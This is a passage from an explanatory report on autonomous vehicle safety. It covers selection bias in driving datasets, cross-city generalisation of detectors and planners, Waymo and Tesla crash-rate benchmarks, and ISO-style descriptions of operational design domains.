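Adding a sensor can introduce new selection bias. Yoldas and colleagues cite research in which detectors that combined ordinary and thermal cameras generalised poorly because their training data were unbalanced. In principle, a developer can easily measure how lidar affects the gaps in detection between groups of pedestrians by running the same recordings through its system with and without the lidar data and comparing how early it detects each group.

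Careful driving can also protect people whom the detector finds late. As with the unstable labels in Tempe, a car could slow down for any small or uncertain figure near the kerb without first classifying it as a child.

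## Where driving data are recorded: datasets, cities and rare events

A network can learn from a street scene only after a car records it, a person or program keeps the recording and, usually, an annotator labels it. Each step leaves out some cases that cars using the network will later encounter. Researchers have measured the combined effect by training systems in one city or country and testing them in another, where accuracy often falls sharply. A small amount of local data restores much of the lost accuracy, but data on rare events are harder to collect.

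### From the road to the training set

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical data pipeline. A team first lists what the dataset must contain, such as a minimum number of traffic lights or a share of night driving, and then plans the shortest routes that meet these requirements. This saves money, but the cars will record anything missing from the list only by chance.

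The drivers' working hours and the weather also limit what a dataset can include. KITTI, an influential dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, contains only daytime driving in clear weather.

A car with several cameras and a lidar records far more than a company wants to transmit, so software uses rules called triggers to decide which clips to upload. Hard braking, a driver taking over or a low confidence score can each cause an upload. Engineers then keep the clips that meet a requirement or seem likely to improve the network, and remove redundant ones. A filter that compares whole scenes may discard a clip of an ordinary street with one strange object in it as a near-duplicate.

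Annotators then label objects using a list of classes that differs between datasets. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, compared five datasets and found that Waymo labelled every kind of vehicle as a car. Ford F-Series pickups are labelled as cars in Argoverse, recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh, but some of them are labelled as trucks in nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. A detector trained on one dataset can therefore score lower on another even when it locates the vehicles correctly.

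Finally, the team splits the data into training and test sets. If both contain frames from the same video, or drives along the same street, a network can score well by memorising the place. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on software that builds maps from sensor data. The researchers found that the training and test sets of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 share locations, and that performance dropped significantly when they separated the sets geographically. The original test scores were therefore a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar streets.

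### Mistakes that a confidence trigger misses

Many developers look for recordings on which the current network is uncertain. *RoCA* (2026), a method for adapting driving systems to new surroundings, prioritises such samples for annotation. This is efficient, because another thousand easily recognised cars would add little. But it misses objects that the network labels wrongly with high confidence, like the electric scooter rider labelled a pedestrian.

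Suppose a fleet passes 100 bicycles with trailers and 100 scooter riders each week, and its detector mislabels all of them. The detector gives the trailers low confidence scores, so the trigger uploads clips of 90 of them. It labels the scooter riders as pedestrians with high confidence, so the trigger uploads clips of only two. After retraining, the detector labels 90 of the 100 trailers correctly, but it still mislabels the scooter riders because two clips were too few to help.

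| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on the road each week | 200 | 110 |
| Wrong labels among uploaded clips | 92 | 11 |

Errors have fallen by 45% on the road but by 88% in the uploads, so the team would think it had nearly solved the problem. Most of the errors it saw would also have been in low-scoring clips, which would seem to justify the trigger.

A better trigger uses evidence other than the detector's confidence. A fast-moving "pedestrian" is probably riding something, and a closer view a moment later often corrects the first label. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a "critic" model to flag poor driving in its recordings, which can reveal confident errors that affected how the car drove. Of these methods, only random sampling gives every recorded case a known chance of selection, as the weights in the first section require. But if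 the fleet uploaded one clip in 1,000 at random, it would collect one of these scooter riders only about every ten weeks.

### What the public datasets contain

Companies keep most of their training data private, so the published evidence comes largely from public datasets. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) compares many of these and adds a new one made up of dashcam videos from YouTube. The chipmaker NVIDIA has released a dataset much larger than the older research ones. KITScenes Multimodal, described in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), was recorded in Karlsruhe, where earlier data had also been recorded, and in two other German cities. Waymo's 2025 end-to-end dataset consists of rare events.

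| Dataset | Places | Hours | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 6 | Clear days |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 5.6 | Day, night, rain |
| Waymo Open Dataset (perception) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 11.3 | Day, night, varied weather |
| Waymo end-to-end (2025) | Unnamed cities | About 12 | Rare events |
| NVIDIA | 25 countries, over 2,500 cities | 1,727 | Day and night |
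| KITScenes Multimodal (2026) | Karlsruhe, Frankfurt, Sindelfingen | 11.8 | Summer to the following spring |
| CROWD (2026) | 10,538 places in 238 countries and territories | 36,204 | Day and night, no crashes |

NVIDIA's dataset contains driving from 25 countries. In a 2025 announcement, NVIDIA said the collection would cover the United States and two dozen European countries, which also makes 25. If NVIDIA kept to that plan, the dataset contains no driving from Africa, Asia, South America or Australia.

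CROWD covers every inhabited continent, but unevenly. The 158 places with the most footage make up 1.5% of all places but at least 12% of the hours, with more than 100,000 seconds each. Alam and colleagues supply weights to balance places and countries. They left out crashes because people tend to post dramatic clips, which would make collisions look far too common. CROWD is therefore better for studying ordinary traffic, but it can't be used to learn what a crash looks like.

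CROWD's labels come from an automatic detector with a standard list of 80 classes. The list includes elephants, zebras and giraffes but no kangaroos or electric scooters, so the footage may well contain scooter riders that nobody can find by searching the labels.

*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing division between huge, automatically labelled datasets for training and small, carefully checked ones for testing. Labelling a whole fleet's recordings by hand costs too much. The division is sensible as long as the test sets do not have the same gaps as the training sets.

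### Train in Germany, test in the United States

Wang and colleagues trained lidar-based car detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the others. Their main detector scored 85.3 on Waymo's American recordings when trained on them, but only 11.9 when trained on KITTI. These are average precision scores for fully visible cars within 30 metres, and a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 0.7. Comparing the boxes from above, which ignores height, gave scores of 90.1 and 45.2.

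The detectors had found most of the cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size. On KITTI, when the researchers lowered the required overlap to below 0.4, detectors from the other datasets did about as well as the one trained there. The average car in KITTI is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, while the average in Waymo's data is 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79. Even if a detector placed an average KITTI box entirely inside an average Waymo car, the overlap would be only:

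(3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) ≈ 0.53

To correct the training data, the researchers then resized the labelled boxes and the lidar points inside them, using only the average car sizes in the two datasets. They trained the detector further on the altered scenes. The method required no labelled recordings from the new country.

| Method | KITTI to Waymo | Waymo to KITTI |
|---|---|---|
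| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Correction for average size | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Further training on ten labelled local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| True size supplied for each detected car | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Detector trained on the target dataset | 85.3 | 82.5 |

The size correction recovered slightly more than half of the lost accuracy in each direction. Using ten labelled scenes recovered about 80%. Adding the average size difference to the finished boxes worked badly, because the detector had already partly adjusted its sizes.

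These scores exaggerate the immediate danger, since a car is still detected as an obstacle even if its box is the wrong size. Lidar measures the near side directly, and the detector has to estimate the hidden part. A box 90 centimetres too short could still matter when the self-driving car has to pass behind a crossing pickup.

Part of the difference also comes from annotation. Waymo's boxes include side mirrors, unlike KITTI's. Average car width differs by 49 centimetres between the datasets, but by only 14 in the sales figures that Wang and colleagues collected for the two countries. Their experiment therefore measures the effects of changing labelling rules and lidar equipment as well as country. Still, *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, 2024) tested nine newer detectors and found that adjusting for size was crucial when moving between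 locations.

An average cannot correct every local difference. In 2017, Volvo said that kangaroos confused its animal detection system, which it had developed in Sweden with animals such as moose. The system used the ground as a reference for distance, and a hopping kangaroo leaves the ground. If a camera is h metres up and the animal's feet are z metres off a flat road at distance d, they line up with a point on the road at:

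d × h / (h − z)

If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 30 metres away has its feet half a metre off the ground, the kangaroo would appear to be 47 metres away. More recordings of moose would not have revealed this error.

### Planners in unfamiliar cities

A change of city can affect the path that an end-to-end system plans. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) divided nuScenes by city, trained a planner on about two hours of data from one city, and compared its planned paths over three seconds with the human driver's.

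| Trained in | Tested in | Average error | Paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |

The researchers attribute the lopsided result partly to Singapore's driving on the left. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the planner trained in Singapore also had to switch sides of the road and did much better. The pattern also reversed in a second test with four cities and a different planner, where training in Singapore gave the worst average score in the other cities. The researchers trained each system only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

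A planner's score in its home city gives little warning of such a failure. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a different planner with almost the same error in Boston, 0.61 metres. In three districts of Singapore its error rose to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres, roughly double, compared with a tenfold rise for the first planner. The planner's collision rate was 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village, so the result of a test in Singapore also depends on the streets chosen.

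That study's remedy lets the system adjust itself while driving, without labelled examples. It recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy, measured by path error. Naeinian and colleagues pretrained the image network on unlabelled driving scenes. With the best version of this pretraining, a planner trained in Boston had an error of 0.79 metres there and 0.95 in Singapore, but one trained in Singapore had an error of 2.50 metres there and 3.50 in Boston. The unlabelled scenes also came from nuScenes, which covers both cities, so the network may already have trained on images of the supposedly new streets.

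Local recordings helped far more. When Naeinian and colleagues trained the first planner on both cities, its average error across them was 0.69 metres, although Singapore contributed less than two hours of recordings. Part of this improvement may be due to streets that appear in both the training and test sets. *RoCA* reports a similar result for another planner trained in Boston, whose error in Singapore was 0.55 metres after ordinary further training on local data and 0.49 metres with the paper's own method. A company entering a new city therefore has good reason to record there first, but a few hours of recordings will cover only common situations.

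### Collecting rare events on purpose

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 4,021 segments of up to 20 seconds for *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's dataset of rarer cases, such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Waymo's web page for the related research challenge puts the frequency below 0.003%, but the mileage supports the higher figure.

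The rules use labels that Waymo's software had already generated for detected objects, their tracks and their predicted movements, so a rule for cyclists who lose control cannot select a cyclist the software never detected. Similarly, searching for unusual pedestrians in the labels Uber's software produced while driving would not have found Elaine Herzberg. Waymo reduced this problem by choosing some scenes by hand and using Gemini to search for certain unusual objects, but people still had to think of which objects to search for.

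The human reviewers removed ordinary scenes from the selection but could not recover rare events that the rules had rejected. Waymo could estimate how many the rules missed by having people review a random sample of the discarded miles. The choice of test moments also favours successful detection, because raters pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, and an event it never responded to has no such frame.

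Most segments in Waymo's dataset come from three cities, and segments from other cities appear only in the test set. This makes the dataset particularly useful for testing, because a system cannot do well on those segments by memorising the streets. But Waymo has withheld the cities' names, so outsiders cannot work out which kinds of place are missing.

Xu and colleagues scored planned paths by how closely they matched paths that human raters had rated out of ten. Training a simple model on the rare events raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving it more camera views added another 0.08, and choosing among several planned paths added 0.09. The gain from training on rare events is small and could be chance, but the training set contained only 2,037 short clips. So far, the evidence for using the dataset to test models is stronger than the evidence that training on it improves them.

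Eskandar found that lidar detectors became more robust to bad weather when trained on additional clear-weather data than when trained on bad-weather data. Recording more of a difficult condition is therefore not always the best way to train for it, although a developer would still need bad-weather recordings to discover this.

### More miles or more variety

A larger fleet encounters more rare events without anyone planning for them. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. An event that happens once every 100 million miles would occur about 90 times in that distance, and probably not at all in the 6.4 million miles that Waymo searched. Tesla has had trouble finding even its own crashes in its data, though, and it would still have to find those 90 clips.

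Recording more driving in the same place is a poor substitute for variety. In Naeinian and colleagues' four-city test, Las Vegas supplied 73 hours of training data and Boston only 12, but the standard version of the planner did best in unfamiliar cities when trained in Boston. The comparison is imperfect because the set of unfamiliar cities changed with the training city.

### Scenes that nobody recorded

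Developers can also generate scenes with a world model, a network that produces a moving, controllable version of a road. Waymo introduced one in February 2026, based on Google DeepMind's general model Genie 3. It generates camera images and lidar readings. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

Such a generator can supply events that Waymo's own cars never recorded, because Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of video. It can generate an elephant, for example, because other cameras had recorded elephants. Ordinary video contains no lidar readings, so the model has to infer how the animal would appear to that sensor. An engineer can request a known danger or let the generator vary scenes at random, but both methods depend on what the model has learned. A model trained before electric scooters existed might have produced one by accident, but nobody could have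 relied on it to show how people would ride them.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues similarly count recording and synthesis as sources of new data, but only recording as a source of new data about the real world.

Generated data can help when the developer knows what is missing. *CityGen* (2026) uses a detailed map to create images in the style of a target city, and reports that training on them improves detection and planning there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) lets simulated vehicles practise on the new city's map. Vehicles first trained on data from Singapore improved substantially in Boston and Pittsburgh without recordings of people driving there. Both methods start from a map of the target city, so they address gaps in places the developer has already identified.

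A planner that learns in simulation loses some accuracy on real roads. In *RoCA*'s tests, a planner trained on simulated driving had an average error of 0.98 metres on real recordings from nuScenes. *RoCA* reduced this to 0.68 metres without training the planner on any of those recordings, and to 0.44 metres with further training on them. Real recordings therefore still improved the planner, although this simulator was not a world model like Waymo's.

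A developer could measure what its generator adds by withholding all its real recordings of one hazard, such as flooded streets. It would train one system with generated floods and another without them, then test both on the withheld recordings. If the first system did better, that would justify some confidence in generated versions of similar hazards. The developer couldn't run this test for a hazard that nobody has recorded.

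## Crash statistics and the roads they come from

A fleet's crash rate, like a driving dataset, depends on where the cars drive. An operator chooses its cities, streets and hours, and some of these are far more dangerous per mile than others. A low crash rate can therefore come from good driving, easy roads or both.

### Streets and freeways

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and drive 60% of their miles on freeways. Their average is:

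0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 crashes per million miles

Fleet A drives only on streets and has 4 crashes per million miles. That is a third more than the human average across all roads, but a third less than the human rate on streets. Fleet B drives almost entirely on freeways, so comparing it with the overall human average makes it look safer than it is.

| | Share of miles on freeways | Street rate | Freeway rate | Overall rate | Human rate on the same mix of roads |
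|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60% | 6 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fleet A | 0% | 4 | none | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Fleet B | 95% | 8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.25 |

Fleet B crashes more often than human drivers on both kinds of road, but it looks 39% safer than the average driver overall. For a fair comparison, the last column uses a benchmark that weights the human crash rate on each kind of road by the fleet's own mileage there. Fleet B crashes 46% more often than that benchmark.

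This applies the weighting from the first section to human crashes instead of test cases. It corrects only for differences that have been measured for both the fleet and human drivers. If Fleet A avoids the worst streets, a split between streets and freeways will not show it.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crashes over those miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

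Crashes are counted differently for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo has had to report minor contacts that few drivers would mention to the police, so it concentrates on crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

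Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two private cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as either car, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. To match locations more closely, Waymo uses a method it calls a dynamic benchmark, which divides the map into small cells:

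benchmark = sum over cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

If Waymo drives a lot in a crowded downtown map cell, the human crash rate there counts heavily in the comparison. The published comparison adjusts for place but not for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The table shows some of the results. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts and account only for random variation in Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the benchmark.

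| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
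| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The serious-injury figure is the least certain, because it is based on three crashes and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Comparing crashes by type can reveal a worse result for one group, such as cyclists, that a good total would hide. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles.

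### An independent count

For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 22%.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same urban areas, again without freeways. Waymo's cars therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). The study depends on Waymo for the mileage, since no law requires operators to publish it and most do not.

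| | Share of Waymo's miles | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 56% | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 32% | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 10% | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 1% | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The human total reflects where people drive rather than where Waymo drives, so it could contain the same error as the freeway example. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a benchmark of 3.84 and a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result. Austin has had only two crashes, too few to draw a conclusion from yet.

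For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human injury-crash rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's page gives 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets it serves, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Waymo's method is fairer in principle, but it requires good estimates of how much people drive in each small area.

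The 35% figure probably understates Waymo's advantage for another reason. Police records probably omit many minor human crashes in San Francisco, since injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes there but only 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, the institute's figures show a 76% reduction in San Francisco, against 90% on Waymo's page, so the advantage is large with either benchmark, though its size varies considerably.

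### Comparing crashes without mileage

Another method needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on self-driving cars with the mix among human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a share of driverless cars' crashes that was at most 56% of the share for human drivers. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the figure was at most 46%.

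In a rear-end collision between two cars, one strikes the other, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. Jang found that the self-driving cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Abrupt braking could also produce this ratio, by causing other drivers to hit the self-driving cars more often. The institute's mileage-based figures count against that explanation, because other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones. That estimate is uncertain, and its interval just includes no difference.

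Jang also shows how easily an analyst can misread the federal reports. Waymo lists the operator of a driverless car as "none", but Cruise listed a remote operator, so a search for "none" finds almost only Waymo's reports. Companies tow self-driving cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even after slight damage. The self-driving car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Treating any tow as a sign of severity makes reversing crashes appear ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but none of those crashes qualifies if only tows of the other vehicle count.

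The operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them, and it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, according to the recorded points of contact. Human readers may notice more, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description to decide which car struck which. Their total crash rate is therefore more dependable than their finding that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often, which is based on two crashes.

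### What the comparisons leave unmatched

In a Bloomberg essay quoted by Fortune (2026), David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, objected that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". He wrote that in January 2026, before the institute's study. The study weakens his objection but doesn't remove it, because an equivalent trip would also match the weather, the time of day, the car and the driver.

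Weather can explain little of the gap so far. Waymo has paused service during storms, while people keep driving, so its miles probably omit some of the worst conditions. But only 5% of the human crashes in the institute's study happened on wet roads. Removing all of those crashes without removing any miles lowers the human rate only from 4.06 to 3.86, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower. However, neither the Waymo data nor the human data in Waymo's own comparison includes appreciable snow. In a snowy city, the same calculation would allow weather to have a much larger effect.

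Crash comparisons that ignore time of day may be unfair to Waymo. In the institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when human crash rates are higher. If so, a benchmark averaged over the whole day underestimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove at the same hours as Waymo.

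The cars themselves seem to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for the newest ones. Waymo carried out the comparison with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it is not independent.

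Average human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it is measuring its effect on existing traffic. That is the right benchmark for deciding whether robotaxis reduce crashes overall, but beating it doesn't show that they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate and warn that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a fleet safe.

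Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have nobody inside to hurt. Jang looked at crashes that involved a tow, a deployed airbag or a visible injury, even a minor one. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had someone in it. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injury rates. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag point is a good one, because Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

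Zipper's question is also about trips, and robotaxis drive empty miles between them. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the institute's study, 48% involved an empty car. If the same share of its miles was empty, Waymo had about 2.5 crashes, including those in empty cars, for every million miles it drove with a passenger. That is 39% below the human rate instead of 68%. The comparison is harsh on Waymo because human taxi drivers cover empty miles too, but it suits a passenger who would otherwise have driven.

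The published crash rate excludes new cities and freeways. All 271.3 million miles come from the five areas, although Waymo operates in more than ten cities. Waymo (2025) earlier left Atlanta out of its comparison because the cars had driven too little there. This is statistically sound, but it means the published rate never covers a city's first months of service, when unfamiliar streets are most likely to cause trouble.

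### Tesla's 3.11 million miles

In October 2026 Tesla reported that its driverless robotaxis had covered 3.11 million miles between 22 January and 18 October without injuring anyone, deploying an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, the company estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions, 4.1 collisions that deployed an airbag and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

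Some of the three zeros are stronger evidence than others. If crashes happen independently, the chance of none when x are expected is e^(−x). For pedestrians and cyclists that is e^(−0.52), or 59%, so an average driver would probably have hit none either. For injuries it is about 1 in 9,000, which would be strong evidence of a lower injury rate if the benchmark matched Tesla's driving.

Tesla counts an injury only if its car made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo counts such crashes regardless of fault. The robotaxi was clearly not to blame, but Tesla's rule should also apply to the human figure. If that figure, 9.1, includes every injury crash involving a human driver, roughly half of those crashes should be excluded.

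The roads also matter. According to the blog Live in the Future, Reuters reported that Tesla's service areas in Miami, Houston and some later cities were limited to quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre. Austin supplied 68% of the miles, so this affects only part of the total. But if the filter halved the expected number of injury collisions to about 4.6, and easier roads halved it again to 2.3, an average driver would have a 10% chance of having no injury collisions.

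The report also omits a good deal of driving:

- miles with a safety monitor in the car, including all of the Bay Area service, where the law requires one;
- test drives in Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis, that still have steering wheels;
- freeways, because the driverless service does not use them.

AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that four Cybercabs with human test drivers crashed in September 2026 while using Tesla's driver assistance system, one of them at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Two of the crashes caused injuries. Tesla withheld the written descriptions of the crashes as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the system did.

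NHTSA's separate file for automated driving systems contains 43 crashes of Tesla robotaxis, with and without monitors. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. These figures are weak evidence of how fast the cars usually drive, although AutoGuide connects them with the slow streets Tesla uses. In the institute's study, 58% of all the self-driving cars were stopped just before their crash, and only 5% were travelling at 25 mph or more.

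*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, counts 24 driverless crashes among the 43, 15 of them in August and September. It also identifies five crashes in which a remote human was driving the robotaxi, three of them since the service became driverless. Remote driving goes beyond remote assistance, and more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox include no such case. To its credit, Tesla includes crashes under remote control in its safety report, but they provide little evidence of how well the software drives.

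Some of Tesla's critics make the opposite mistake with benchmarks. Fortune (2026) compared 14 crashes in about 800,000 mostly supervised miles in Austin with an average of one human crash every 500,000 miles, and concluded that Tesla crashed eight times as often. By the institute's figures, human drivers in Austin would have had about 2.8 police-reported crashes over that distance, which makes Tesla's count five times as high. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were worth reporting to the police, the ratio would be close to one. That percentage is probably too low, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts in June 2025, about when the service began.

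By December Tesla was claiming more than 10 million autonomous miles, but UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* notes that the company did not say how many were supervised. Without that figure, the total can't be used to calculate a driverless crash rate.

### A good average and a repeated failure

A rare situation has little effect on an average even if the car handles it very badly. Suppose it makes up one mile in 10,000, and Waymo's cars have injury crashes there at 100 times their usual rate. They would be about 18 times as dangerous as the average human driver on those miles. Yet their overall rate would rise by only:

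0.0001 × (100 − 1) ≈ 1%

The reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

Crash rates leave out many driving failures. Waymo knows of no collision from its cars passing stopped school buses, so those violations add nothing to its crash rate. Its drives into closed freeway lanes would be left out even if someone had been hurt, because the benchmark covers only surface streets. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) also describes robotaxis blocking bike lanes and delaying emergency crews, and reports that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Tesla's record has the same limitation. NHTSA is examining reports that its robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, but no collision resulted, so the zeros in Tesla's crash record are unchanged.

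Waymo's average also combines results from every software version the company has used. The faulty release behind the school bus recall was on most of the fleet for roughly nine weeks, or about 18 million miles. If a release like that doubled the rate of injury crashes during that time, it would cause about 12 extra crashes. The overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, too small a change to suggest a fault. Quarterly figures would reveal the change sooner, though with more statistical uncertainty.

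A total can hide the risk to one group of people in the same way. Suppose children make up 5% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, or about five of the 93 expected on Waymo's page. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes could then have involved five children and two adults. Children would be no safer than with human drivers, and the published reduction would still be 93%. There is no evidence that this has happened, but ruling it out would require knowing the pedestrian's age in each crash, for both Waymo and human drivers.

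## Standards and calculations for finding what a domain description omits

A car can have a low crash rate and still handle a particular situation badly every time, so developers need other ways to find what its domain model leaves out. Several standards now cover how to describe the ODD, search it for hazards and track unexpected events in service. Standards cannot list a condition that nobody has thought of, but simple calculations can indicate how much is still missing.

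### A short ODD and what it leaves out

J3016 defines the ODD but does not give a format for writing one. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a taxonomy for this purpose, ISO 34503. It has three main branches: scenery (the road and its surroundings), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own motion). An imaginary robotaxi service might use it to declare this ODD:

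| Branch | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped city streets with limits up to 35 mph; junctions with signals or stop signs | Freeways, tunnels, railway crossings, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight, or night with street lighting; rain up to 7.6 mm an hour | Snow, standing water, visibility below 150 metres |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists, pedestrians; own speed up to 35 mph, or 25 mph in rain | Trams, animals on the road |

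This description is far more useful than "city driving in good weather" because a test engineer can check each entry. The entry for lower speed in rain also helps, since it links two attributes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal that UN guidance should mention such links between particular values as well as between attributes.

The description still omits a great deal. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik list conditions they found relevant in their work on self-driving vehicles. They point out that typical ODD descriptions are simplistic and people with little experience struggle to fill in the "other" category.

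Many of their entries concern behaviour. The imaginary ODD includes pedestrians, but some pedestrians cross far from an intersection, direct traffic without being police officers, or attack the car. Drivers join funeral processions, and residents reserve parking spaces with chairs. Other entries concern things that resemble hazards, such as a bouncing drink can, a steel plate over roadworks or falling leaves.

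The list also covers the car's own condition, which a description of its surroundings leaves out. Smashed insects can cover a sensor, the cleaning fluid can run out, and a heavy or uneven load can change how the car handles. A company may also move a car to a region where traffic signals are horizontal or some stop signs are blue.

Koopman and Fratrik also want developers to record how often they expect each element to occur, and which ones are rare but still in scope, such as toll booths and police stops. An ODD normally states only what is allowed, but an analyst needs these frequencies to calculate the weights that correct a test average for selection bias.

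The list dates from 2019, so most of the failures described in earlier sections can serve as a test of it:

| Failure | Does the list include it? |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk (Uber, 2018) | Yes, but the list came after the crash |
| Person trapped under the car (Cruise, 2023) | No |
| Stopped school bus (Waymo, 2025–2026) | Only under traffic laws in general |
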